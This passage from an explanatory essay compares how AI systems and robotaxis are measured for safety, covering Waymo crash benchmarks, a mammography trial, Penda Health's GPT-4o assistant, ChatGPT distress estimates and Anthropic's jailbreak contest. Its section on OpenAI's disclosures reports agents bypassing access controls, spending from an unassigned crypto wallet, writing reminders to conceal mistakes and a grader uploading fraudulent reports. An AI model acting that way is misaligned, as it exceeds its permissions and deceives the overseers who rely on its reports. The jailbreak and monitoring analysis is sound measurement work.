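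### The insurance institute's count

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers used a simpler human baseline and did the difficult matching on the Waymo data. They read the companies' crash narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

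They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, involved a human driving, or were not crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. Of the remaining 736, they judged 80 to be police-reportable and another 79 to be "maybe" cases, and they counted both. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, and in 64 of those 89 there was no driver in the car.

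Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had a rate of 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. This result depends heavily on the judgement about reporting. The sample had 372 driverless incidents before that step, and counting them all would make Waymo's rate about 80% higher than the human rate. Counting only the 25 definite cases among the 64 would make it 88% lower.

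The 68% reduction covers all police-reportable crashes, including those that only damaged property. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%. They excluded seven Waymo crashes with unknown injuries. If all seven injured someone, the reduction would be about 72%.

The results for individual cities differ more. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance, so with one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been almost 50% lower than theirs.

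The two benchmarks for injury crashes are far apart in San Francisco, where the institute's human rate was 1.27 per million miles and Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported injuries accounts for almost the whole difference between the two sources. In San Francisco it would raise 1.27 only to 1.87, and Waymo's benchmark would still be 3.6 times as high. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to geography. Teoh and colleagues used a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, although Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city. They acknowledge the mismatch, which probably biases their comparison against Waymo. Even so, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is 47% below the institute's uncorrected 1.27.

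California's records may also be incomplete. Scanlon and colleagues noted that some of the state's police agencies pass on few or none of their damage-only crashes. Injuries made up 53% of the human crashes in the institute's San Francisco data but only 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if many minor crashes in San Francisco were missing. Missing crashes would lower the human rate for all crashes and help explain why Waymo's advantage there was only 35%.

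IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that it is impossible to know how often other companies' driverless cars crash, because companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that met the same standard, but the institute could not calculate a rate without the mileage. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and location. They also warn that researchers cannot keep reading crash narratives by hand as the fleets grow.

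Researchers can compare the kinds of crashes even without mileage data. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify federal crash reports from every company. A much smaller share of driverless crashes than human crashes involved a single vehicle or a turn across another vehicle's path. This comparison doesn't measure how often crashes happen, so a company could have the same mix of crashes as Waymo but ten times as many per mile.

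### Objections to the comparison

The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being safer than humans "still an unlivable standard". The trade news site ArenaEV adds that the average includes very old cars without modern safety technology, and would prefer to compare robotaxis with people driving new cars.

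Waymo replies that its benchmark is meant to measure how crashes change when its cars replace the driving people do now. To calculate a crash rate for sober and attentive drivers, it would need to know how many miles they drive, and nobody records that. The researcher Noah Goodall got around this with an estimate, using studies of everyday driving to adjust the average towards a "sober, rested, attentive, and cautious" driver, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, instead compared injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars made little difference.

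Waymo's margin is also large enough to hold against a stricter baseline. Even at the unfavourable end of the interval, its cars have about 21% as many injury crashes as the average driver, so a careful driver would have to be nearly five times safer than average to match them. An average can't show, however, that the cars meet Koopman's case-by-case standard.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Of the 167 driverless crashes that Jang examined, 28% injured someone. The share was 44% when the car was occupied, and 66% for human crashes. If Waymo's injury crashes rose by the same proportion as from 28% to 44%, its 82% reduction would shrink to about 72%. This is a rough figure, because trips with passengers may differ from trips without them. Waymo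 points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82%. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the result.

Waymo also built the benchmark that it beats. Its methods have passed peer review, and anyone can download the crash list and the mileage. Researchers from Waymo and the insurance institute jointly published a list of good practice, *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025). Waymo's researchers concede that more data gives a company more chances to pick flattering results. They recommend publishing benchmarks before the miles accumulate and letting outsiders check the analysis.

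The institute's study is such a check, but it depends on Waymo's mileage and on crash narratives that the companies wrote. Jang found that the wording of these narratives matters. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but a language model given the company's account produced the same finding in only seven. An independent count of miles and a sample of the crash videos would address this objection better than another analysis of the same files.

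A crash rate also leaves out harms such as the obstruction of fire crews, although Waymo's figures do include crashes in which another car hits a stalled robotaxi. More traffic could cancel some of the benefit. Waymo argues that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, but the threshold is higher than that. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, more than 5.6 robotaxi miles would have to replace each human mile before injury crashes increased. That calculation leaves out any effect of congestion on other drivers, and no injury benchmark measures the time people lose in traffic.

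### Which human to compare with a general-purpose model

A robotaxi takes the place of a human driver on the same trip. The alternative to a general-purpose model depends on who is using it. A parent who asks a chatbot about a child's rash at midnight might otherwise have phoned a doctor, searched the web or waited until morning. If the chatbot gave bad advice in 5 cases out of 100, the doctor in 3 and the web search in 15, the developer could truthfully say either that the chatbot was worse than a doctor or that it gave bad advice a third as often as a web search.

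The right baseline depends on the decision. A clinic that wants to replace a nurse's advice line should compare the model with its nurses. A developer that wants to know whether a public chatbot does more good than harm needs to know what its users would have done otherwise, which will vary among them. For misuse, the usual question is how much the model adds to what a novice could do with a web search. Comparing the model with a novice who has no help would count information that anyone can find as part of the model's effect. Comparing it with an expert could hide a danger, since a model that knows less than a chemist may still be very useful to someone who knows no chemistry.

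*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human abilities, recommends using a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. It also recommends giving people and models the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample is closest to Waymo's average driver and has the same weakness, because a model that beats it on legal questions may still be much worse than a lawyer.

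Many test developers provide no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 tests for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 47 of those included a score. Just one specified how much time its human participants had, and just one specified their screen resolution. If people had ten seconds per image on a small screen, a model may have outscored them only because of those conditions.

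*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to describe how they recruited human participants and how the human test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and justify another point of comparison. Recruitment can change the human baseline as much as the choice of city changes Waymo's. A developer that pays specialists by the hour will probably get a stronger baseline than one that pays students per answer.

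The number of participants matters too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks evaluators to justify their sample size and state the smallest difference they could detect. Suppose 20 people attempt a task and 10 succeed. The 95% interval for the human success rate runs from 27% to 73%, so a model that succeeds 60% of the time could be better or worse than people. Running the model another thousand times would not settle which is better, because the uncertainty is in the human score. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 385 people. For Waymo, by contrast, the human record is enormous, and the small number of robotaxi crashes limits what anyone can conclude.

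Waymo's reweighting is also useful for testing other AI systems. Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, while people make errors on 2% and 8%. If 90% of the tasks are easy, the model's error rate is 1.9% and people's is 2.6%. If only 50% are easy, the model's is 5.5% and people's is 5%. The model does better than people on the first mix of tasks and worse on the second, so a developer needs to weight its test to match the tasks users ask for, and to publish the weights so that others can check them.

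Human errors in office work are even harder to count than unreported crashes. Few employers record how often their staff delete the wrong file, whereas an AI agent's software can log every file it deletes. A developer could give people and the agent the same tasks, and have the same graders check all the results without knowing which came from the agent. The developer would also have to publish how many tasks the agent completes in ordinary use. Otherwise outsiders who read about the agent's failures couldn't calculate a failure rate, just as the insurance institute couldn't calculate Cruise's crash rate from 41 crashes without the mileage.

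## A mammography trial and ChatGPT: AI with and without a fixed task

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because both do the same job and a crash is a failure for either. Some medical AI can be compared with doctors for similar reasons. In Sweden's national breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a method that used an AI program. The program first rated each image's risk of cancer from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist then read the images rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10.

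### Cancers that appear between screenings

Jessie Gommers, of Radboud University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI. The rest were interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a 12% reduction.

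Multiplying these rates by the number of women gives about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The detection percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. AI-supported screening therefore found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the extra cancers it found may have been slow-growing tumours that would have surfaced years later or never. Finding such a tumour raises the detection rate without helping the woman, so interval cancers are the better measure of harm.

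The result on that measure is uncertain, because with counts this small the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. A trial with an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction would need about 1.2 million women. Gommers and colleagues set out to show only that reading with AI was not worse than double reading by more than a margin set in advance, and they succeeded. False alarms did not increase. In each group, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

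The trial has what a crash-rate comparison needs: a program with one task, a defined failure (a missed cancer), a measure of exposure (the number of women screened), and a baseline (double reading). The baseline is better than Waymo's because women were randomly assigned to one method or the other. The researchers therefore did not need to correct for differences between the groups, as Waymo does for differences between streets.

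The result applies to the program and the radiologist together, so it is more like a safety record for driver assistance than for a robotaxi. It also applies to only one version of the software, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The full results came out three years after the last woman joined the trial, and a general-purpose model would probably have been replaced several times in that period.

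Even when the task is fixed, results depend on the conditions of the test. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes an experiment in which radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, radiologists had found 61% of these cancers. In the experiment, they found 81% without AI and 75% with it, and they raised far more false alarms than in ordinary screening, especially without AI. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, detection was higher with AI. The studies differ in other ways too, but anyone who had relied on the experiment alone might have expected screening to find fewer cancers with AI.

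### A general-purpose model in Nairobi clinics

A general-purpose model can come closer to this position if an organisation gives it one task. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, did this in early 2025 with AI Consult, an assistant it built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. AI Consult reads a clinician's notes at set points during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but may then ignore it.

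Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians who had the assistant with colleagues who did not. Penda had randomly divided the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, leaving 57 with the assistant and 49 without. The assistant ran silently for the second group so Penda could see which alerts it would have raised. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

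The paper reports the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, which together give the error rates. For example, preventing one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by 5.5 percentage points. This is a 16% relative reduction, so clinicians without the assistant made a diagnostic error in about 34.5% of visits.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
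|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

The assistant clearly helped, but physicians still found a treatment error in 49% of the visits where clinicians had the assistant. Without the comparison group, that figure would have made it look dangerous.

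Physicians identified the errors in this study by reading written records, and their judgments are less solid evidence than a crash or a diagnosed cancer. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement was only moderately better than chance. Clinicians with the assistant also wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters, but the raters did not know which group each visit belonged to, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's involvement biased the scores.

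Patients' own reports were less conclusive. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of the outcome data was missing. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 24,000 answers in each group, roughly three times as many as Penda had.

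Korom and colleagues also found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate. They suggest patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they thought they needed. User approval is therefore weak evidence that advice was good, which is also a problem for chatbot developers that rely on thumbs-up ratings.

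Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and the assistant's advice had not caused harm in any of them. If staff had noticed and reported every case of such harm, its rate over the AI group's 20,589 visits would be below about 1 in 6,900. But they almost certainly didn't report everything that went wrong, since the physicians' ratings imply treatment errors in thousands of visits. One patient in each group died after the assistant had produced red alerts. The clinician in the group without AI could not see the alerts, and it is unclear whether the clinician in the AI group saw them.

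The assistant's effect also depended on how Penda introduced it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which is indistinguishable from no change. They fell by 13% after Penda made the alerts faster and coached clinicians to act on them. The evidence therefore applies to GPT-4o with a particular prompt, in clinics that worked hard to make it useful. We can infer little from it about what happens when a patient in Nairobi asks the same model for advice at home.

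### Why ChatGPT has no single failure rate

ChatGPT's users ask for recipes, legal advice, companionship and help with tax returns. These uses differ in what counts as a failure and in the harm a failure causes, so dividing total failures by the number of conversations would give a misleading failure rate.

Suppose a million conversations include 999,000 everyday requests and 1,000 from people in a mental health crisis. The model makes mistakes in 2% of the everyday requests and responds badly in 5% of the crises. An update then halves the everyday mistakes to 1% but doubles the bad responses in a crisis to 10%. Total failures drop from 20,030 to 10,090, so the overall failure rate nearly halves, even though twice as many people in a crisis get a bad response.

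Measuring one kind of conversation separately is more useful. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) did this for three kinds of distress. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so the reported shares of users can be converted into numbers of people.

| Possible signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
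|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows cannot be added together because some people appear in more than one. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give yearly totals either, because many of the same people return week after week. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also covers implicit ones.

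To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each kind of distress, checked them with outside clinicians, and used a detection system to look for the signs in real conversations. These conversations are so rare that small detection errors can change the estimates a lot. Suppose that 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly, giving an estimate of 0.16% instead of 0.07%. A detector that raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases would give 0.035%. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases and warns that the estimates "may change materially", but it doesn't report either error rate in the post.

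Even a perfect detector would not produce a harm rate, because the table counts users who may have been in distress, and many of them would have been in distress before they opened ChatGPT. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly to them. OpenAI says that an update to GPT-5 cut responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80% in real use, but it does not say how common those responses had been. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%.

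OpenAI does publish absolute scores from its tests. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model followed the guidelines 91% of the time. OpenAI chose those conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, and it warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. We therefore can't apply the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people and conclude that 108,000 of them get a bad response every week. The mammography experiment had the same problem, since half of its images showed cancer. Clinicians who rated the model's responses also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so whether a response counts as bad depends partly on who rates it.

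The Swedish researchers could count the women who later had a cancer diagnosis, but OpenAI usually can't see what happens to users after they close the window. Some may have called a helpline because ChatGPT suggested it, and others may have got worse after hours of talking to it. No one knows what the same people would have done without a chatbot, so there is also no baseline for comparison.

### Heavy use without a disaster

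Even if nobody has measured a harm rate, wide use is good evidence that a popular model is reasonably safe from harms that are frequent, easy to see and easy to trace to the model. Its hundreds of millions of weekly users would surely have noticed them. A chatbot that told one user in a thousand to mix bleach with ammonia, for example, would quickly lose its reputation.

The argument weakens as harms become harder to see. Suppose that people notice a certain kind of harm, and trace it to the chatbot, in a fraction d of cases. If there are N cases in all, an average of dN will come to light. By the rule of three, a record with no known cases shows, at 95% confidence, that dN is below about 3, and so

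N < 3/d

If every case comes to light, there were at most about three, which would be an excellent record for 800 million users. If only one case in 10,000 comes to light, there could have been 30,000. This limit does not depend on the number of users, so a larger user base lowers the possible rate per user but not the possible number of hidden victims.

Delayed harms are especially easy to miss. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports cancers diagnosed in the two years after screening, and a researcher who stopped counting after a month would have missed most of the interval cancers. If students who use chatbots for every essay end up writing worse as adults, the effect will take more than two years to appear, and few people will connect it with a particular model. Rare events are easy to miss too. If a disaster happens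 once in ten years on average, there is a 67% chance that it would not have happened in the four years since ChatGPT's release.

A harm can also affect many people slightly. Suppose a chatbot raised the share of users with signs of suicidal planning from 0.150% to 0.165%. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 120,000 more people each week. They would look no different from the other 1.2 million, so reading conversations one by one would not reveal the effect, but comparing randomly chosen groups could. With about 1.1 million users in each group, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, if the signs were measured accurately. No chain of clinics could run a trial that large, but the two groups together would be less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

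Past use is also weak evidence about abilities a model has just gained. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and monitoring. Billions of earlier chats could not have revealed these failures, because a model that answers one question at a time has little chance to persist with a forbidden approach for hours.

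### OpenAI's 19 agent incidents

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports of misalignment, meaning cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced the first six. By 16 October there were 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an internal model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model OpenAI was testing found a cryptocurrency wallet it had not been given and made a payment from it.

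These reports are valuable because they show engineers what can go wrong. But the count of 19 is almost useless for measuring how often it goes wrong, because it comes without the number of tasks the agents completed. If they completed a million tasks, there was one known incident in about 53,000 tasks, and if they completed a billion, one in about 53 million. Most robotaxi companies similarly don't publish mileage with their crash reports.

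It is also unclear what counts as one incident. One of the first six consists of 27 occasions on which a model left itself notes about not being subservient to people (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Another, in which a model wrote itself reminders to conceal mistakes, happened "many" times. OpenAI also calls an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites the "wiki incident", and researchers found about 17,000 of the agents' posts on a single disused German wiki (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*). Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes changes Waymo's benchmark by a factor of less than two, but the choice of unit could change the count of OpenAI's incidents by a factor of thousands. The dates are uncertain too, because Forlini places the earliest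 of the 19 incidents in January, although one of them includes an example from October 2025.

Most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June, but that doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI's agents have behaved better since. OpenAI may have run more agents in those months or searched those months' records more thoroughly. It didn't learn of three of the June incidents until August or September, so incidents from the autumn may still be missing from the count. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations, which could raise the count even if the agents behave better.

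What companies choose to publish adds further uncertainty. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI disclosed the wiki episode only after outside researchers had described it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue covering several companies, relies mostly on public reports and warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed. It sorts incidents by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop them, from routine checks to an active investigation. A shared scale of this kind would let outsiders compare similar incidents, as they do when they count only crashes in which an airbag deployed. But a company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will still appear worse than one that does neither, unless both also report how much their agents were used and how closely they were monitored.

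### Logs that would turn use into evidence

A useful log would start with the amount of use. For an agent, it would record every task, the model version, the kind of work and the tools the agent could use. An agent that can only read files cannot delete them, so its tasks should not count towards a deletion rate. The developer would also need to define each kind of failure before looking at the results, and decide whether 27 similar notes count as one failure or 27.

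Someone then has to find the failures. Automatic checkers miss some, so people need to review a sample of the tasks the checkers pass as well as those they flag. Suppose an agent completes a million tasks and a checker flags 2,000 of them. Reviewers look at 500 of the flagged tasks and find 100 real failures, which suggests about 400 among the 2,000. They also look at 10,000 tasks picked at random from the 998,000 that the checker passed, and find no failures. By the rule of three, the checker could still have missed up to about 300. The agent therefore failed in roughly 400 to 700 tasks, allowing for some sampling error in the estimate of 400. A company that reviewed only flagged tasks would have reported 400 failures and couldn't have estimated how many the checker missed.

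The human sample matters more now that models grade other models. In the hospital case, an automatic grader marked some of the offending answers as correct. In the most recent of the 19 incidents, on 6 October, a model acting as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

A developer also needs a way to find failures that it has not defined. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a reasoning model uses users' replies, such as an angry response or a request to undo something, to identify what the model they were talking to did wrong. The method cannot find mistakes that users fail to notice, such as a wrong drug dose that sounds right, so experts also need to check answers without relying on the user's reaction.

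Measuring the effect of an update requires a comparison as well. A developer could give the new version to a random group of users for a few weeks, keep another group on the old version, and apply the same checks to both. This would show whether the new version is better than the old one, which the developer has to decide when it releases an update, but not whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one. To find that out, researchers would have to recruit volunteers and randomly ask some of them to stop using the chatbot, and people in a crisis could not safely take part without careful supervision.

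Outcomes are the hardest to record. A developer could ask permission to contact a random sample of users later, as Penda does when it phones patients after eight days. Only about 40% of Penda's patients responded, even though they had visited a clinic, given their consent and left a phone number. Chatbot users may be less willing to respond, particularly those who used a chatbot because they didn't want anyone to know. Linking conversations to medical records would give better information about hospital admissions and deaths, but it would also create a very sensitive dataset. An independent research body could hold the linked records and publish only totals, so that neither the developer nor the public could see what happened to any one user.

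## Anthropic's jailbreak contest: users who look for failures

Most hazards a driverless car meets, such as rain, roadworks and careless drivers, don't adapt to exploit weaknesses in its software. This is partly why Waymo's past crash rate is a reasonable guide to its next million miles. A general-purpose model also has users who want it to fail, for example so that it gives them instructions for a weapon, and who keep trying until it does.

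### Traffic cones on robotaxis

Robotaxis have also had a few adversaries. In July 2023 an activist group called Safe Street Rebel showed on TikTok that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet of a Waymo or Cruise car would disable it, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*. The car doesn't move until someone removes the cone. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reported dozens of incidents by September. The protesters thought the cars were unsafe and drew resources away from public transport, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, while Waymo called the protest "vandalism". In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo car, and in June 2025 protesters in Los Angeles burned several more.

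These attacks have little effect on crash rates. A car stopped by a cone has not hit anyone, and arson is not a traffic crash, so neither adds to the injuries and airbag deployments that Waymo compares with human driving. The attacks are also slow, because somebody has to stand next to each car. Mission Local (2023) followed four protesters on bicycles who met at about 9.30 one Saturday evening and reached their third and last car at 10.40. Anyone who tried to make a robotaxi crash would risk injury and arrest, and would have to start again with the next car. By contrast, a stranger in another country can easily copy a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards and use it a minute later.

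### The private and public rounds

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden questions, so it could help someone through a whole project rather than just one step.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence against universal jailbreaks with two filters, one for what the user writes and one for what the model answers. Anthropic wrote a list of principles, called a constitution, which allows, for example, recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then generated many example prompts and answers, both allowed and forbidden, and Anthropic trained the filters on them.

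To test a prototype of its jailbreak filters, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built an improved version and tested it automatically with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The filters reduced the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%, or about 440 prompts. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase that could be due to chance. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

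In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public round in which entrants tried to get its model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the task. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

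All four successes came in the last two days of the seven-day contest. If a success had been equally likely on each day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. Late successes were to be expected, because participants had to work through eight levels and Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day. Even so, the lack of successes in the first five days was a poor predictor of the next two.

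Anthropic says the public round was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. Both points are fair, but real attackers may have more time and money, and may not want to report what they find.

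### Why ordinary traffic is a poor guide

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the model's filters to pass blocked requests to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions never triggered this fallback. The figure is useful to someone deciding whether to pay for the model, but it is almost no help in judging how often attackers succeed, because a few hundred attackers among millions of users could succeed every time without noticeably changing it.

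If each attempt to break a safeguard had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1 in 10,000, a thousand independent attempts have a 9.5% chance of at least one success. But one person's attempts are rarely independent, because the person can learn from each refusal. Someone guessing a password from 1,000 possibilities has a 1 in 1,000 chance on the first guess, but after 900 wrong guesses, the next has a 1 in 100 chance.

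The table compares a constant p of 1 in 10,000 with the p of an attacker who starts at the same value and learns fast enough to double it after every hundred attempts.

| Attempts | Chance of a breach, constant p | Chance of a breach, p doubling every 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 27% |
| 700 | 6.8% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |

The doubling is invented, and real attackers may learn more slowly or stop improving. But a developer who tested only the first hundred attempts would see no difference between the two columns. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) offers some evidence that adaptation matters in practice. It found that most successful attacks were adaptive, while the models blocked nearly all attacks that relied on fixed disguises.

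Sharing makes the problem worse, because once someone publishes a method that works, p may be close to 1 for everyone who reads about it until the developer fixes the weakness. Driving has no similar effect, since one car's skid on ice doesn't make the next car more likely to skid.

### Effort to breach

Bev Littlewood, whose work on failure-free operation bears on RAND's mileage problem, addressed this question with colleagues in the 1990s. Reliability engineers measure failures against time, but a computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach and still be easy to break into. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed measuring breaches against the attacker's effort. Effort includes money, time, skill and experience, as well as preparation that the owner never sees, such as practising on a different system.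 It also includes bribes, which take no time but are more likely to work if they are larger.

If E is the effort an attacker spends before the next breach, the security of the system is described by

R(e) = P(E > e)

This is the probability that the system is still unbroken after the attacker has spent effort e. The average of E is the expected effort to breach. For the two attackers in the table, it is 10,000 attempts for the one with a constant p and about 580 for the one who learns.

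If the chance of a breach per unit of effort stays at a constant λ, then R(e) = e^(−λe) and the expected effort is 1/λ, as with random mechanical failures. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that λ stays constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which should lower their chances over time, but they also learn about the system, which should raise them. These effects might roughly cancel, but only experiments could show whether they do. Some systems might never be breached, however much effort attackers made, in which case the expected effort is infinite.

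The constant-rate formula also implies that only the total effort matters, so a thousand people trying for an hour each are as dangerous as one expert working for a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues questioned this too, and their doubt applies to Anthropic's contest. Participants in the public round spent 3,700 hours in total, about two years of full-time work, but averaged only 11 hours each. A small team that spent two years on the same filters might get much further, because it would remember everything it had tried.

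To predict how many breaches will occur next year, a developer must know how much effort a breach takes, how many people will attack, and how hard they will try. The number of attackers and their effort depend on what a breach is worth to them. Littlewood and colleagues set aside the problem of predicting these two quantities. They suggested starting with experiments in which "tame" attackers try to break into a chosen system while researchers record their effort. The 2025 contest resembled such an experiment, though it recorded attackers' hours better than their skill.

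### Hours, dollars and severity scores

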